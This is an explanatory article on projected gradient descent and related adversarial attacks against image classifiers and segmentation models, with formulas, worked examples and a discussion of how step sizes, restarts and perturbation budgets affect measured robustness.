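# Projected gradient descent attacks on image classification and segmentation models, and how their strength is measured

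## Image models and adversarial examples

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for altering an image slightly so that a neural network gives the wrong output. The research behind it began at the end of 2013, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could change a network's classification of an ordinary photograph to almost any they chose by adding a pattern too faint for people to notice (*Intriguing properties of neural networks*, 2013). They called the altered images adversarial examples. Researchers have since used such attacks to measure a model's robustness by counting the mistakes it makes under attack. The attacks work on both classifiers and segmentation models, and they rely on the same mathematics used to train them.

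### Classifiers and segmentation models

A classifier takes in a whole image and gives back one label. The image enters as an array of numbers, three colour values for each of $H \times W$ pixels, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The last layer of the network produces one unbounded score per class. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_C$, and the softmax function turns them into positive numbers that sum to one:

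$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

The class with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label. If the logits for cat, dog and fox are 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is "cat".

Training requires a measure of how wrong an answer is, usually the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a fox. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss, which is how much the loss would rise or fall with a tiny change to each weight in the network, and training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. Backpropagation can also hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, and nearly everything an attacker does starts from this second gradient. Attackers use the loss rather than the label because the loss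 changes smoothly, while the label stays constant under most small changes and then jumps, so it has no slope to follow.

A segmentation model gives a label to every pixel: road, sky, pedestrian. Its output is an array of size $H \times W \times C$, with a separate softmax at each pixel. Both Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SegPGD*, and Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, write its loss as the cross-entropy averaged over pixels:

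$$L = -\frac{1}{HW} \sum_{i=1}^{HW} \log p_{i,\,y_i}$$

Here $p_{i,y_i}$ is the probability that the model gives to the true class of pixel $i$.

Engineers commonly build segmentation models from classifiers. *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Shelhamer, Long and Darrell, 2016) showed how to do this for convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters across the image. The final layers of older classifiers connect every input to every output, which discards information about position. The paper treats those layers as filters too, so the network produces a coarse grid of class scores instead of a single set. For example, a converted AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier, produces a 10 × 10 grid for a 500 × 500 image. Interpolation then enlarges the grid to the size of the image. Most later designs also combine a backbone, which extracts features, with a head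 or decoder, which turns the features into pixel labels.

### Scores and datasets

For a classifier the natural score is accuracy, the share of images with the right label. Segmentation has two common scores. Let $n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of true class $i$ that the model assigns to class $j$, and let $t_i = \sum_j n_{ij}$ be the number of pixels of class $i$. In the notation of *Recent progress in semantic image segmentation* (2018), which follows the fully convolutional work, pixel accuracy is

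$$\text{pixel accuracy} = \frac{\sum_i n_{ii}}{\sum_i t_i}$$

and the intersection-over-union (IoU) of class $i$, with its mean over $C$ classes (mIoU), is

$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}, \qquad \text{mIoU} = \frac{1}{C} \sum_{i=1}^{C} \text{IoU}_i$$

Many papers write the same ratio as $TP/(TP+FP+FN)$. For a given class, $TP$ (true positives) counts the pixels of that class that the model labels correctly, $FP$ (false positives) counts the pixels it wrongly assigns to the class, and $FN$ (false negatives) counts the pixels of the class that it misses. In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding*, Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues (2016) sum these counts over the whole test set before dividing, and leave out pixels that the annotators marked as unclear.

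Four datasets recur in this literature. ImageNet is the standard one for classifiers. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe its annual contest, which began in 2010, in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. The version in common use has 1,000 classes and about 1.3 million images, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives the size of its validation set as 50,000 images. Pascal VOC is an older collection of general photographs, and its segmentation score counts the background as a class. ADE20K has about 25,000 everyday scenes. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) labelled them densely, down to parts of objects, in *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, and segmentation work usually scores 150 classes. Cityscapes has 5,000 finely labelled street scenes, mostly from German cities, and scores 19 classes. When Cordts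 and colleagues had different people label 30 of those scenes twice, the two versions agreed on 96% of pixels, so even careful human labelling would fall short of a perfect score.

### Vision transformers

The vision transformer (ViT) uses almost no convolutions. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted the transformer, an architecture designed for text, with as few changes as they could. A ViT cuts an $H \times W$ image into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P \times P$ pixels. A 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives a 14 × 14 grid, or 196 patches, and each patch contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector of fixed length, called a token, which is the counterpart of a word in a sentence. The model then adds a learned position embedding to each token, because later layers would otherwise have no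 information about where the patch came from. In a test with five labelled examples per ImageNet class, position embeddings raised accuracy only from 61.4% to 64.2%.

Self-attention is the step that mixes the tokens. Three learned linear maps give each token a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors. Stacking these for all tokens into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, defined attention as

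$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V$$

where $d$ is the length of a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ compares every query with every key. The softmax turns each row of comparisons into weights that sum to one, and a token's new vector is the weighted average of all the values. The division by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the comparisons from growing with the length of the vectors. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large values would push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes, which would hamper training (and, for the same reason, would hamper anyone who wanted to attack the model by its gradient).

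A transformer layer runs several such attention operations, or heads, in parallel and combines their outputs. A small two-layer network then processes each token separately. The layer adds each step's input to its output, so it modifies the tokens rather than replacing them. The "Base" ViT has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 86 million parameters. It is usually written ViT-B/16, where 16 is the patch size.

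There are two common ways to read out a label. Dosovitskiy and colleagues added a learnable class token to the front of the sequence and fed its final state to a linear classifier. The alternative is to average the final patch tokens. Their first attempt at averaging performed very poorly, but they traced the whole difference to the learning rate, and with a suitable one, averaging worked about as well as the class token.

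A convolutional filter covers a small neighbourhood, so information from one corner of an image needs many layers to reach the opposite corner. In a vision transformer (ViT), it can get there in the first layer, so a small change to one patch can affect every token at once. This does not necessarily make a ViT easier to fool, because the trained attention weights may be tiny where the attacker would want them large. Researchers can also inspect these weights, and some explanation maps for transformers start from them.

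For segmentation, the patch tokens matter more than the class token because they still correspond to places in the image. *Segmenter* (Strudel, Garcia and colleagues, 2021) describes two decoders for a ViT. The linear decoder maps each final token to one logit per class, arranges the results in an $H/P \times W/P$ grid, enlarges the grid to full size by bilinear interpolation, and applies a softmax at each pixel. The mask transformer adds one learnable vector per class to the sequence of tokens, runs further transformer layers over the combined sequence, and scores a patch for a class by the scalar product of their two output vectors. It then reshapes and interpolates the scores as the linear decoder does. With either decoder, every operation before the final choice of a label is differentiable, so the gradient of the loss at any pixel can be computed with respect to the input image.

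Patch size sets how coarse the token grid is. With 512 × 512 inputs and 16-pixel patches, each token represents 256 pixels. On ADE20K, Strudel and colleagues measured a Base model's mIoU at 43.1% with 32-pixel patches, 48.1% with 16-pixel patches and 49.5% with 8-pixel patches. Speed fell from 516 images per second with 32-pixel patches to 7 with 8-pixel patches.

*Decoder-Agnostic Token Merging for Vision Transformers* (2026) sorts the decoders used with ViTs into linear, convolutional and transformer-based families. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) removes the separate decoder. Learnable queries join the patch tokens partway through the ViT, and the model predicts one class and one mask for each query. Its training loss depends on matching queries to true segments, unlike the per-pixel loss given above, so an attacker has to choose which of the two losses to increase.

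### Adversarial examples and the first attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly and on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make a classifier $f$ assign the image $x$ to a label $l$ of their choosing:

$$\min_r \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

The last condition keeps the result a valid image, where $m$ is the number of colour values. Finding an exact solution is impractical for a deep network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for label $l$, adjusting the weighting until the network assigned that label. They report that this method never failed on any network they studied. In one example, they altered a set of randomly chosen photographs so that AlexNet classified them as ostriches.

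Adversarial changes to an image can cause far more errors than larger random noise. In experiments on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, adversarial changes with an average distortion of 0.065 (on pixel values from 0 to 1) reduced the accuracy of one network with two hidden layers to zero. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 4.3% of the digits. The adversarial changes were so damaging because of their direction, which random noise almost never matches.

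The attacker needs the gradient to find the direction, and an attack that uses the gradient is a white-box attack. Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, define a white-box attack as one that computes the change using knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. Developers testing their own models always have this knowledge, while outsiders often lack it. However, adversarial examples made for one model sometimes fool another. In the MNIST experiments, digits that fooled one model caused errors in another from 2% to 87% of the time.

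Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, and so raises the loss for the true label $y$. A targeted attack seeks a particular wrong answer $y'$, and so lowers the loss for that one. If $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, the two problems are

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \min_{\delta \in \Delta} L(x + \delta, y')$$

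Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted search and let the size of the change vary. Most later work sets a maximum size and measures how much damage a change within that limit can do. For a segmentation model, $y$ and $y'$ are maps with a label for each pixel. Gu and colleagues define the untargeted goal as a wrong label at every pixel. An attack can partly achieve this goal, unlike an attack on a classifier, whose single label is either right or wrong.

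Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the slow search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The formula moves every colour value by exactly $\varepsilon$, up or down, whichever raises the loss. It comes from treating the loss as a linear function of the image, so that a change $\delta$ raises the loss by $\sum_i g_i \delta_i$, where $g$ is the gradient. If no value may move by more than $\varepsilon$, this sum is largest when each $\delta_i$ has size $\varepsilon$ and the same sign as $g_i$.

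They argue that so small a change suffices because its effects add up across many inputs. For a linear score with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the change above raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input moves by more than $\varepsilon$. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 inputs, so with $\varepsilon = 1/255$, one step of an ordinary 8-bit colour scale, the score rises by about $590m$. If the signs of the changes were random and the weights equal in size, most of the contributions would cancel, and the score would typically change by about $1.5m$.

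Deep networks, though nonlinear, proved linear enough for FGSM to work. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, a network with a normal error rate near 1% misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits and assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. This $\varepsilon$ is a quarter of the full brightness range, which is a noticeable change. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it was acceptable because MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits easily, but this argument does not apply to photographs.

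Adversarial training attacks the current model at each update, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. When Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean and FGSM images equal weight in training, the error rate on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%.

FGSM's single step finds the worst possible change exactly for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes. In a deep network, however, the gradient at $x$ describes the loss only close to $x$, and its direction may be different once the image has moved the full distance $\varepsilon$. Halmosi and Jelasity therefore call FGSM very efficient but rather inaccurate. PGD takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

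## How projected gradient descent builds an attack

PGD searches for the change to an image that raises the model's loss most without exceeding a fixed size. Suppose that no colour value may move by more than $\varepsilon$ and that the result must still be a valid image. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta} \; L(x + \delta, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^m$$

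where $\|\delta\|_\infty$, the ℓ∞ norm, is the largest change to any single colour value. The images that meet the first condition form the ε-ball around $x$, which in this norm is a cube with sides of length $2\varepsilon$. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this maximisation as the inner half of a larger problem, in which the developer chooses weights that keep the maximum as low as possible on average over the data. An attack tries to solve the inner half, and adversarial training tries to solve the whole.

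The loss of a deep network usually has many local maxima inside the ball, where the loss is higher than at any nearby point but perhaps lower than at some point further away. An attack that follows the gradient can end at any of them, so PGD only approximates the true maximum.

### The algorithm

The ℓ∞ version of PGD has seven steps.

1. Add a random number between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to each colour value, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. This is the starting point $x^0$.
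2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image at the current point $x^t$.
3. Move every colour value by the step size $\alpha$, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project onto the ε-ball: if a value is now more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the permitted range.
5. Clip every value to the range from 0 to 1.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 a fixed number of times.
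7. Restart from a new random point, as often as the computing budget allows, and keep the most harmful result for each image.

In symbols, one pass through steps 2 to 5 is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\big)$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the projection and the clipping together. Both set a range for each colour value separately, so they combine into one formula, $\Pi(z)_i = \min\{1,\; x_i + \varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x_i - \varepsilon,\; z_i\}\}$. The method climbs the loss, despite its name. "Descent" comes from optimisation, where the usual aim is to minimise, and climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative.

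The attack takes only a few lines of code. The version in the *Attacks API* documentation for Segmentation Robustness Framework, a library for testing segmentation models, follows steps 1 to 6 in order and returns the image from the last step. It makes a single run, so a user who wants restarts has to call it repeatedly and compare the results.

Taking the sign in step 3 discards the size of the gradient. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) collects criticism of this choice, along with alternatives that use the raw gradient. Mądry and colleagues kept the sign because it makes the step size simpler to choose, since every value moves by exactly $\alpha$ however steep the loss is. But the steps do not shorten near a maximum, so the attack can overshoot it. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that a step size set this way can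 prevent convergence even on convex problems.

The targeted version uses the desired label $y'$ and reverses the step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t - \alpha \, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y'))\big)$$

The attacker can also limit the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change. The step then follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length $\alpha$, as *Prior Convictions* (2018) sets out in a general form that covers both norms. With $g = \nabla_x L(x^t, y)$,

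$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \, \frac{g}{\|g\|_2}\right)$$

To project, the attacker measures the length of the total change $\delta$ and, if it exceeds $\varepsilon$, multiplies $\delta$ by $\varepsilon / \|\delta\|_2$. Clipping to valid pixel values afterwards cannot lengthen the change, so the image stays inside the ball, though the change may end up shorter than $\varepsilon$.

Projection onto an ℓ2 ball never lengthens a step. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) uses this to bound the increase in loss from one step by $\alpha \|g\|_2 + K\alpha^2/2$, where $K$ limits how fast the gradient changes. Where the gradient is small and changes slowly, one step in any direction can therefore add little to the loss.

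### A worked example

Take a linear classifier with three inputs, weights $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and bias $-0.95$. It assigns the positive class when its score, or margin, is above zero. For the input $(0.50, 0.20, 0.90)$, whose true class is positive, the margin is

$$2(0.50) - 0.20 + 0.5(0.90) - 0.95 = 0.30$$

The loss rises as the margin falls, so the attacker lowers the inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. The sign of the loss gradient is $(-1, +1, -1)$ everywhere. Let $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and $\alpha = 0.04$, with no random start.

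| Step | Input after the step | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.20, 0.90) | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24, 0.86) | 0.16 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28, 0.82) | 0.02 |
| 3 | (0.40, 0.30, 0.80) | −0.05 |

Each full step lowers the margin by $0.04 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.14$. A third full step would move every input 0.12 from its original value, so the projection pulls each one back to 0.10. The margin therefore ends at −0.05 instead of −0.12. The classifier now gives the wrong answer, and further steps change nothing because the projection undoes them.

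FGSM moves every input by 0.10 in a single step and reaches the same point, $(0.40, 0.30, 0.80)$, so on a linear model PGD only adds computation.

Under an ℓ2 limit of the same size, the change that lowers the margin most is proportional to the weights. Their Euclidean length is 2.29, so a change of length 0.10 lowers the margin by 0.229, to 0.071, and the label stays correct. The same $\varepsilon$ allows a smaller change in this norm.

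PGD can do better than FGSM when the gradient changes along the way. Suppose a single input can move by $\delta$, and the margin is $0.01 - \delta + 12.5\,\delta^2$. At $\delta = 0$ the margin falls as $\delta$ rises. FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.10$ goes the full distance and raises the margin to 0.035, leaving the classifier further from a mistake than before the attack. PGD with $\alpha = 0.04$ brings the margin to −0.01 in its first step and stays there because the slope is zero. If $\alpha$ were 0.03, PGD would alternate between 0.03 and 0.06 indefinitely without reaching the lowest point at 0.04, though both points still fool the classifier.

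### Step size and number of steps

A common setting is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, $\alpha = 2/255$ and 10 steps, which is also the default for two of the PGD variants in the Segmentation Robustness Framework. A colour value takes $\varepsilon/\alpha = 4$ steps to reach the edge of its range from the original image. After a random start, it may begin near the wrong edge and take up to $2\varepsilon/\alpha = 8$ steps to cross. Ten steps therefore let every value reach either edge, with at least two left over for values whose gradient changes sign on the way.

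Some well-known settings don't let a pixel value cross its whole allowed range. Mądry and colleagues used 7 steps of 2/255 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 40 steps of 0.01 with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST. When they attacked their adversarially trained networks with more steps, robust accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8% on CIFAR-10 (20 steps) and from 93.2% to 91.8% on MNIST (100 steps), so the shorter attacks had made both networks look slightly more robust than they were.

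A very large step instead limits the attack to a few possible changes to each colour value. The Framework's default for PGD itself is $\varepsilon = \alpha = 2/255$. Once a colour value has reached the edge of its range, steps of this size can only place it at $-\varepsilon$, 0 or $+\varepsilon$, unless it also reaches the limits of 0 and 1. With $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$, there are nine possible positions. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used this ratio with 20 steps and three restarts on small networks that classify pictures of clothing, and found that the loss levelled off before the last step.

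Each step requires one gradient computation, so the total per image is the number of steps times the number of starts. FGSM requires one, and the common setting requires ten. The most compute-intensive PGD attack that Mądry and colleagues ran on MNIST, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, requires 2,000.

### FGSM, the basic iterative method and PGD

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), a year before the work of Mądry and colleagues. The method applies FGSM repeatedly with a small step and clips the image after each step. They measured pixels on a scale from 0 to 255, set $\alpha = 1$, and took $\min(\varepsilon + 4,\; 1.25\varepsilon)$ steps, which is 10 when $\varepsilon = 8$. They chose just enough steps to reach the edge of the ball while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

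For an ℓ∞ ball, PGD differs from the basic iterative method only in where it starts. The basic iterative method always starts at the original image, whereas PGD starts at a random point near it. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) also lists PGD's use of projection instead of clipping as a difference, but the two operations are the same for an ℓ∞ ball. The random start makes it useful to restart the attack, because a method that always starts from the same point follows the same path every time.

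Kurakin and colleagues compared the attacks on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. FGSM roughly halved the accuracy of an Inception v3 classifier even at the smallest $\varepsilon$ tested, 2 out of 255, but raising $\varepsilon$ to as much as 32 reduced accuracy little further. The basic iterative method caused more errors than FGSM for any $\varepsilon$ below 48, with finer changes that left the picture recognisable.

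The gap between one-step and multi-step attacks is far wider on models trained to resist FGSM. Mądry and colleagues trained the same large CIFAR-10 network in three ways and attacked each version with $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The table shows the share of 10,000 test images that each version classified correctly.

| Training images | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
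| Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The network trained on FGSM images classified them more accurately than clean images, yet PGD fooled it every time. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) offers an explanation for the high score, called label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to make a simple, predictable change, and a network can learn to recognise that change and infer the label from it. The paper reports the same weakness on ImageNet, where a classifier trained against a one-step targeted attack kept 74.5% accuracy under that attack at $\varepsilon = 8$, but only 3.0% under its iterative version.

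### The case for a universal first-order adversary

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is "universal" among first-order attacks, which use only the loss and its gradient. As evidence, they first ran PGD 20 times on each image, starting from uniformly random points in the ε-ball, and recorded the loss during each run. The loss rose quickly and levelled off within a few steps, and runs on the same image ended at similar values.

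They then chose five test images from MNIST and five from CIFAR-10 and started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, continuing every run until the loss levelled off. They did this for networks trained on clean images and for adversarially trained ones. For each image and network, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, and they were much lower for the adversarially trained networks.

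The runs ended at different points. The distances between these points were close to those expected between random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle. The ball therefore seemed to contain many separate maxima of about the same height. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack restricted to gradients would find significantly better maxima, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all first-order attacks. They acknowledged that some isolated maximum might still be much higher.

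Later summaries often drop that caveat. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025), for example, credits them with arguing that PGD can find the worst-case change within the limit. This stronger claim holds only if different starts reach similar losses on models in general, no higher maximum lies elsewhere in the ball, and a small difference in loss does not matter.

Different starts do not always reach similar losses. On Mądry and colleagues' own MNIST network, going from one start to 20 lowered robust accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%, so for nearly 3% of the digits a later start succeeded where the first had failed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found much larger differences on networks trained with clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two methods that add a penalty on the logits during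 training. They ran PGD from 10,000 starts on single digits and found some for which only a good starting point led to a high loss. They also searched for better step sizes, with these effects on robust accuracy at $\varepsilon = 76.5$ out of 255, which equals 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1:

| PGD setting | Logit squeezing | Clean logit pairing | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 steps of 2.55, 1 start | 70.6% | 62.4% | 95.2% |
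| 200 steps of 50, 1 start | 39.0% | 29.1% | 92.7% |
| 200 steps of 50, 10,000 starts | 5.0% | 4.1% | 88.0% |

Every row shows PGD under the same limit. The claim by Mądry and colleagues holds up fairly well for the kind of network they studied, although the heaviest attack, which used up to two million gradients per digit, lowered accuracy by another seven points. For the two penalised networks, the results from the ordinary setting were almost entirely misleading.

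A higher maximum may exist even when all the starts lead to similar losses. If one starting point in 100,000 led to it, 100,000 independent starts would miss it with a probability of about 37%. All the runs also share one loss and one rule for taking steps, so they may all miss the same adversarial examples. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) describes a case in which PGD failed with 200 steps and 10 restarts, although an exact solver found an adversarial example, because the fixed step size made PGD bounce between the edges of the ball without reaching its corner. A clearer example comes from the ImageNet experiments of Kurakin and colleagues, where at $\varepsilon = 8$ the basic iterative method left an ordinary classifier with 26.4% accuracy, while the iterative attack aimed at the least likely class left it with 1.8%. Both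 are first-order attacks with the same step size and number of steps, and the untargeted one caused fewer errors even though any error would have counted as a success for it.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, compared PGD with an exact method for determining whether an image can be attacked. The method works on networks made of piecewise-linear operations, such as ReLU, $\max(0, z)$. It rewrites the network as linear constraints with yes-or-no variables and uses a solver to search the ball for an image that gets a wrong label. Given enough time, the solver either finds one or proves that none exists. For a small MNIST network trained for provable robustness, PGD caused errors on 4.11% of the 10,000 test digits at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, while the exact figure was 4.38%, so PGD missed 27 digits. For a network of the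 same design trained for $\varepsilon = 0.4$, PGD caused errors on 39.22%, while the exact figure was 48.98%, so it missed 976 digits.

PGD was most likely to miss a digit's adversarial examples when the nearest one lay close to the limit $\varepsilon$. Small differences in loss can matter here, because near the decision boundary, where the predicted label changes, a slightly higher loss can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Durgule also found similar average loss curves for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracy.

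Researchers can train networks to contain adversarial examples that strong attacks miss. *SoundnessBench* (2024) planted examples in networks during training and kept only those that several strong attacks failed to find. Of the 26 networks, 22 had at least seven of these, most of them very close to the decision boundary. The result does not show how often such examples arise in ordinary training.

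PGD misses some adversarial examples because of faults in the gradient that an attacker can correct. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) identifies three, including a loss of zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Compensating for them changed the measured accuracy of provably trained networks by 0.58 to 1.61 percentage points. In one case, the measured accuracy came within 0.46 points of the proven minimum, so improved first-order attacks can come very close to measuring the true accuracy under attack on some models.

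If PGD finds an adversarial example, the model has made an error, but if it finds none, one may still exist. Accuracy under any attack is therefore only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst possible change, as Mosbach and colleagues note. The exact method of Tjeng and colleagues cannot compute this worst-case accuracy for a vision transformer, because the softmax in its attention layers is not piecewise linear, and the largest network they tested had about 107,000 ReLU units.

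## The perturbation budget

Any accuracy measured under attack depends on the perturbation budget ε. In the ℓ∞ norm, ε limits how much each colour value can change, but not how many values change or what pattern the changes form, so an even brightening, a fine grain and the faint outline of another object can all use the same budget. The value of ε also does not specify the pixel scale, the image resolution, or the loss, steps and restarts that the attacker uses. Two experiments with the same ε can therefore differ greatly in severity.

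### Where the usual values come from

Goodfellow and colleagues based one argument for a small ε on how computers store images. An 8-bit image has 256 levels per colour channel, so it discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the full range. They argued that if a perturbation alters every value by less than this, the predicted class should stay the same, at least when the classes are well separated. The argument covers changes of up to about one level, so it can't justify an ε of 8/255.

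Kurakin and colleagues tried ImageNet budgets from 2 to 128 out of 255, then limited their remaining experiments to a maximum of 16, because people perceive such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and attacks within that limit already caused many errors. With FGSM, accuracy fell almost to zero as ε rose from 32 to 128, but by then people could not recognise the images either, so the errors were no longer evidence of a weakness in the model.

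The custom of using 8/255 on small colour photographs goes back to Mądry and colleagues, who set the budget at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.3 for MNIST. They wanted the permitted changes to capture perceptual similarity, but they give no reason for either number where they set it. Budgets varied at first. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), for example, used 4/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on a reduced version of ImageNet.

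In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) tested models on the full ImageNet at both 4/255 and 16/255. When they introduce 4/255, they explain that each value may move up or down by 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, but not why they chose 4. For *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) fixed the budget at 4/255 for ImageNet and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 for the two CIFAR datasets. They took these values from the literature and described them as chosen so that the true label should stay the same. The exact numbers seem to be based more on custom than on measurement.

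Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument would be one reason for a smaller budget on ImageNet, since a 224 × 224 image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image.

Some researchers adjust the budget to their data. *SORA* (2026) keeps 8/255 for most datasets, citing previous work, but lowers it to 3/255 for TissueMNIST, a set of greyscale tissue images, to avoid accidentally changing the true label. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its main comparison at 8/255. Models trained at the larger budget were slightly less accurate on clean images, but the overall trends stayed the same.

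### Does a small budget keep the true label?

The usual case for a small ε has three premises:

1. People cannot see a change that is no larger than ε in the chosen norm.
2. Human judgement settles the true label, so a change that people cannot see leaves the label as it was.
3. A correct classifier gives every image its true label.

It follows that if the model changes its label anywhere inside the ε-ball, the model is wrong. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states the second premise and defines robustness by a "perceptibility metric", a measure of how noticeable a change is. Replacing that metric with a norm requires the first premise, which is the weakest of the three.

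A norm measures the size of a perturbation but ignores how the changes are arranged, which affects how visible they are. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel changes many values sharply along the edges of objects, yet few viewers would notice. At ε = 8/255, a uniform brightening is hard to spot without the original alongside, but a regular pattern of the same amplitude can stand out. Faint grain is also easier to see in a clear sky or on a painted wall, where neighbouring pixels are almost equal, than in grass or gravel.

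Street scenes contain a lot of sky and road, where small changes are easier to see. Halmosi and Jelasity estimate that changes to Cityscapes images become visible at about 0.015, or 3.8/255, and they call changes of 0.03 "rather visible". By that standard, 8/255 does not meet the premise that the changes are invisible, and the limit that Kurakin and colleagues accepted is four times too large.

However, a visible change can leave the true label the same. People can still read MNIST digits after a change of 0.25, for example. The argument therefore requires only that no image in the ball has a different true label, which is how Croce and colleagues put it, rather than that the changes be invisible. Whether this weaker premise is true depends on the data.

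MNIST and FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, have images of the same size and format, but a budget that suits one may not suit the other. The usual MNIST budget is 0.3, but according to *Beneficial Perturbations Network for Defending Adversarial Examples* (2020), a change of 0.3 makes FashionMNIST pictures difficult to classify even for people. The value is open to question for MNIST too. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* lists 0.3 both among its ordinary training budgets and among those it describes as large enough to change an image's class. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the assumption that a perturbed image keeps its class fails completely.

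Classes that differ only in faint details need a smaller budget, which is why Goodfellow and colleagues restricted their argument to well-separated classes. In segmentation, the assumption that a perturbation within the budget leaves the correct label unchanged is least reliable along object boundaries, where even careful annotators disagree about clean images.

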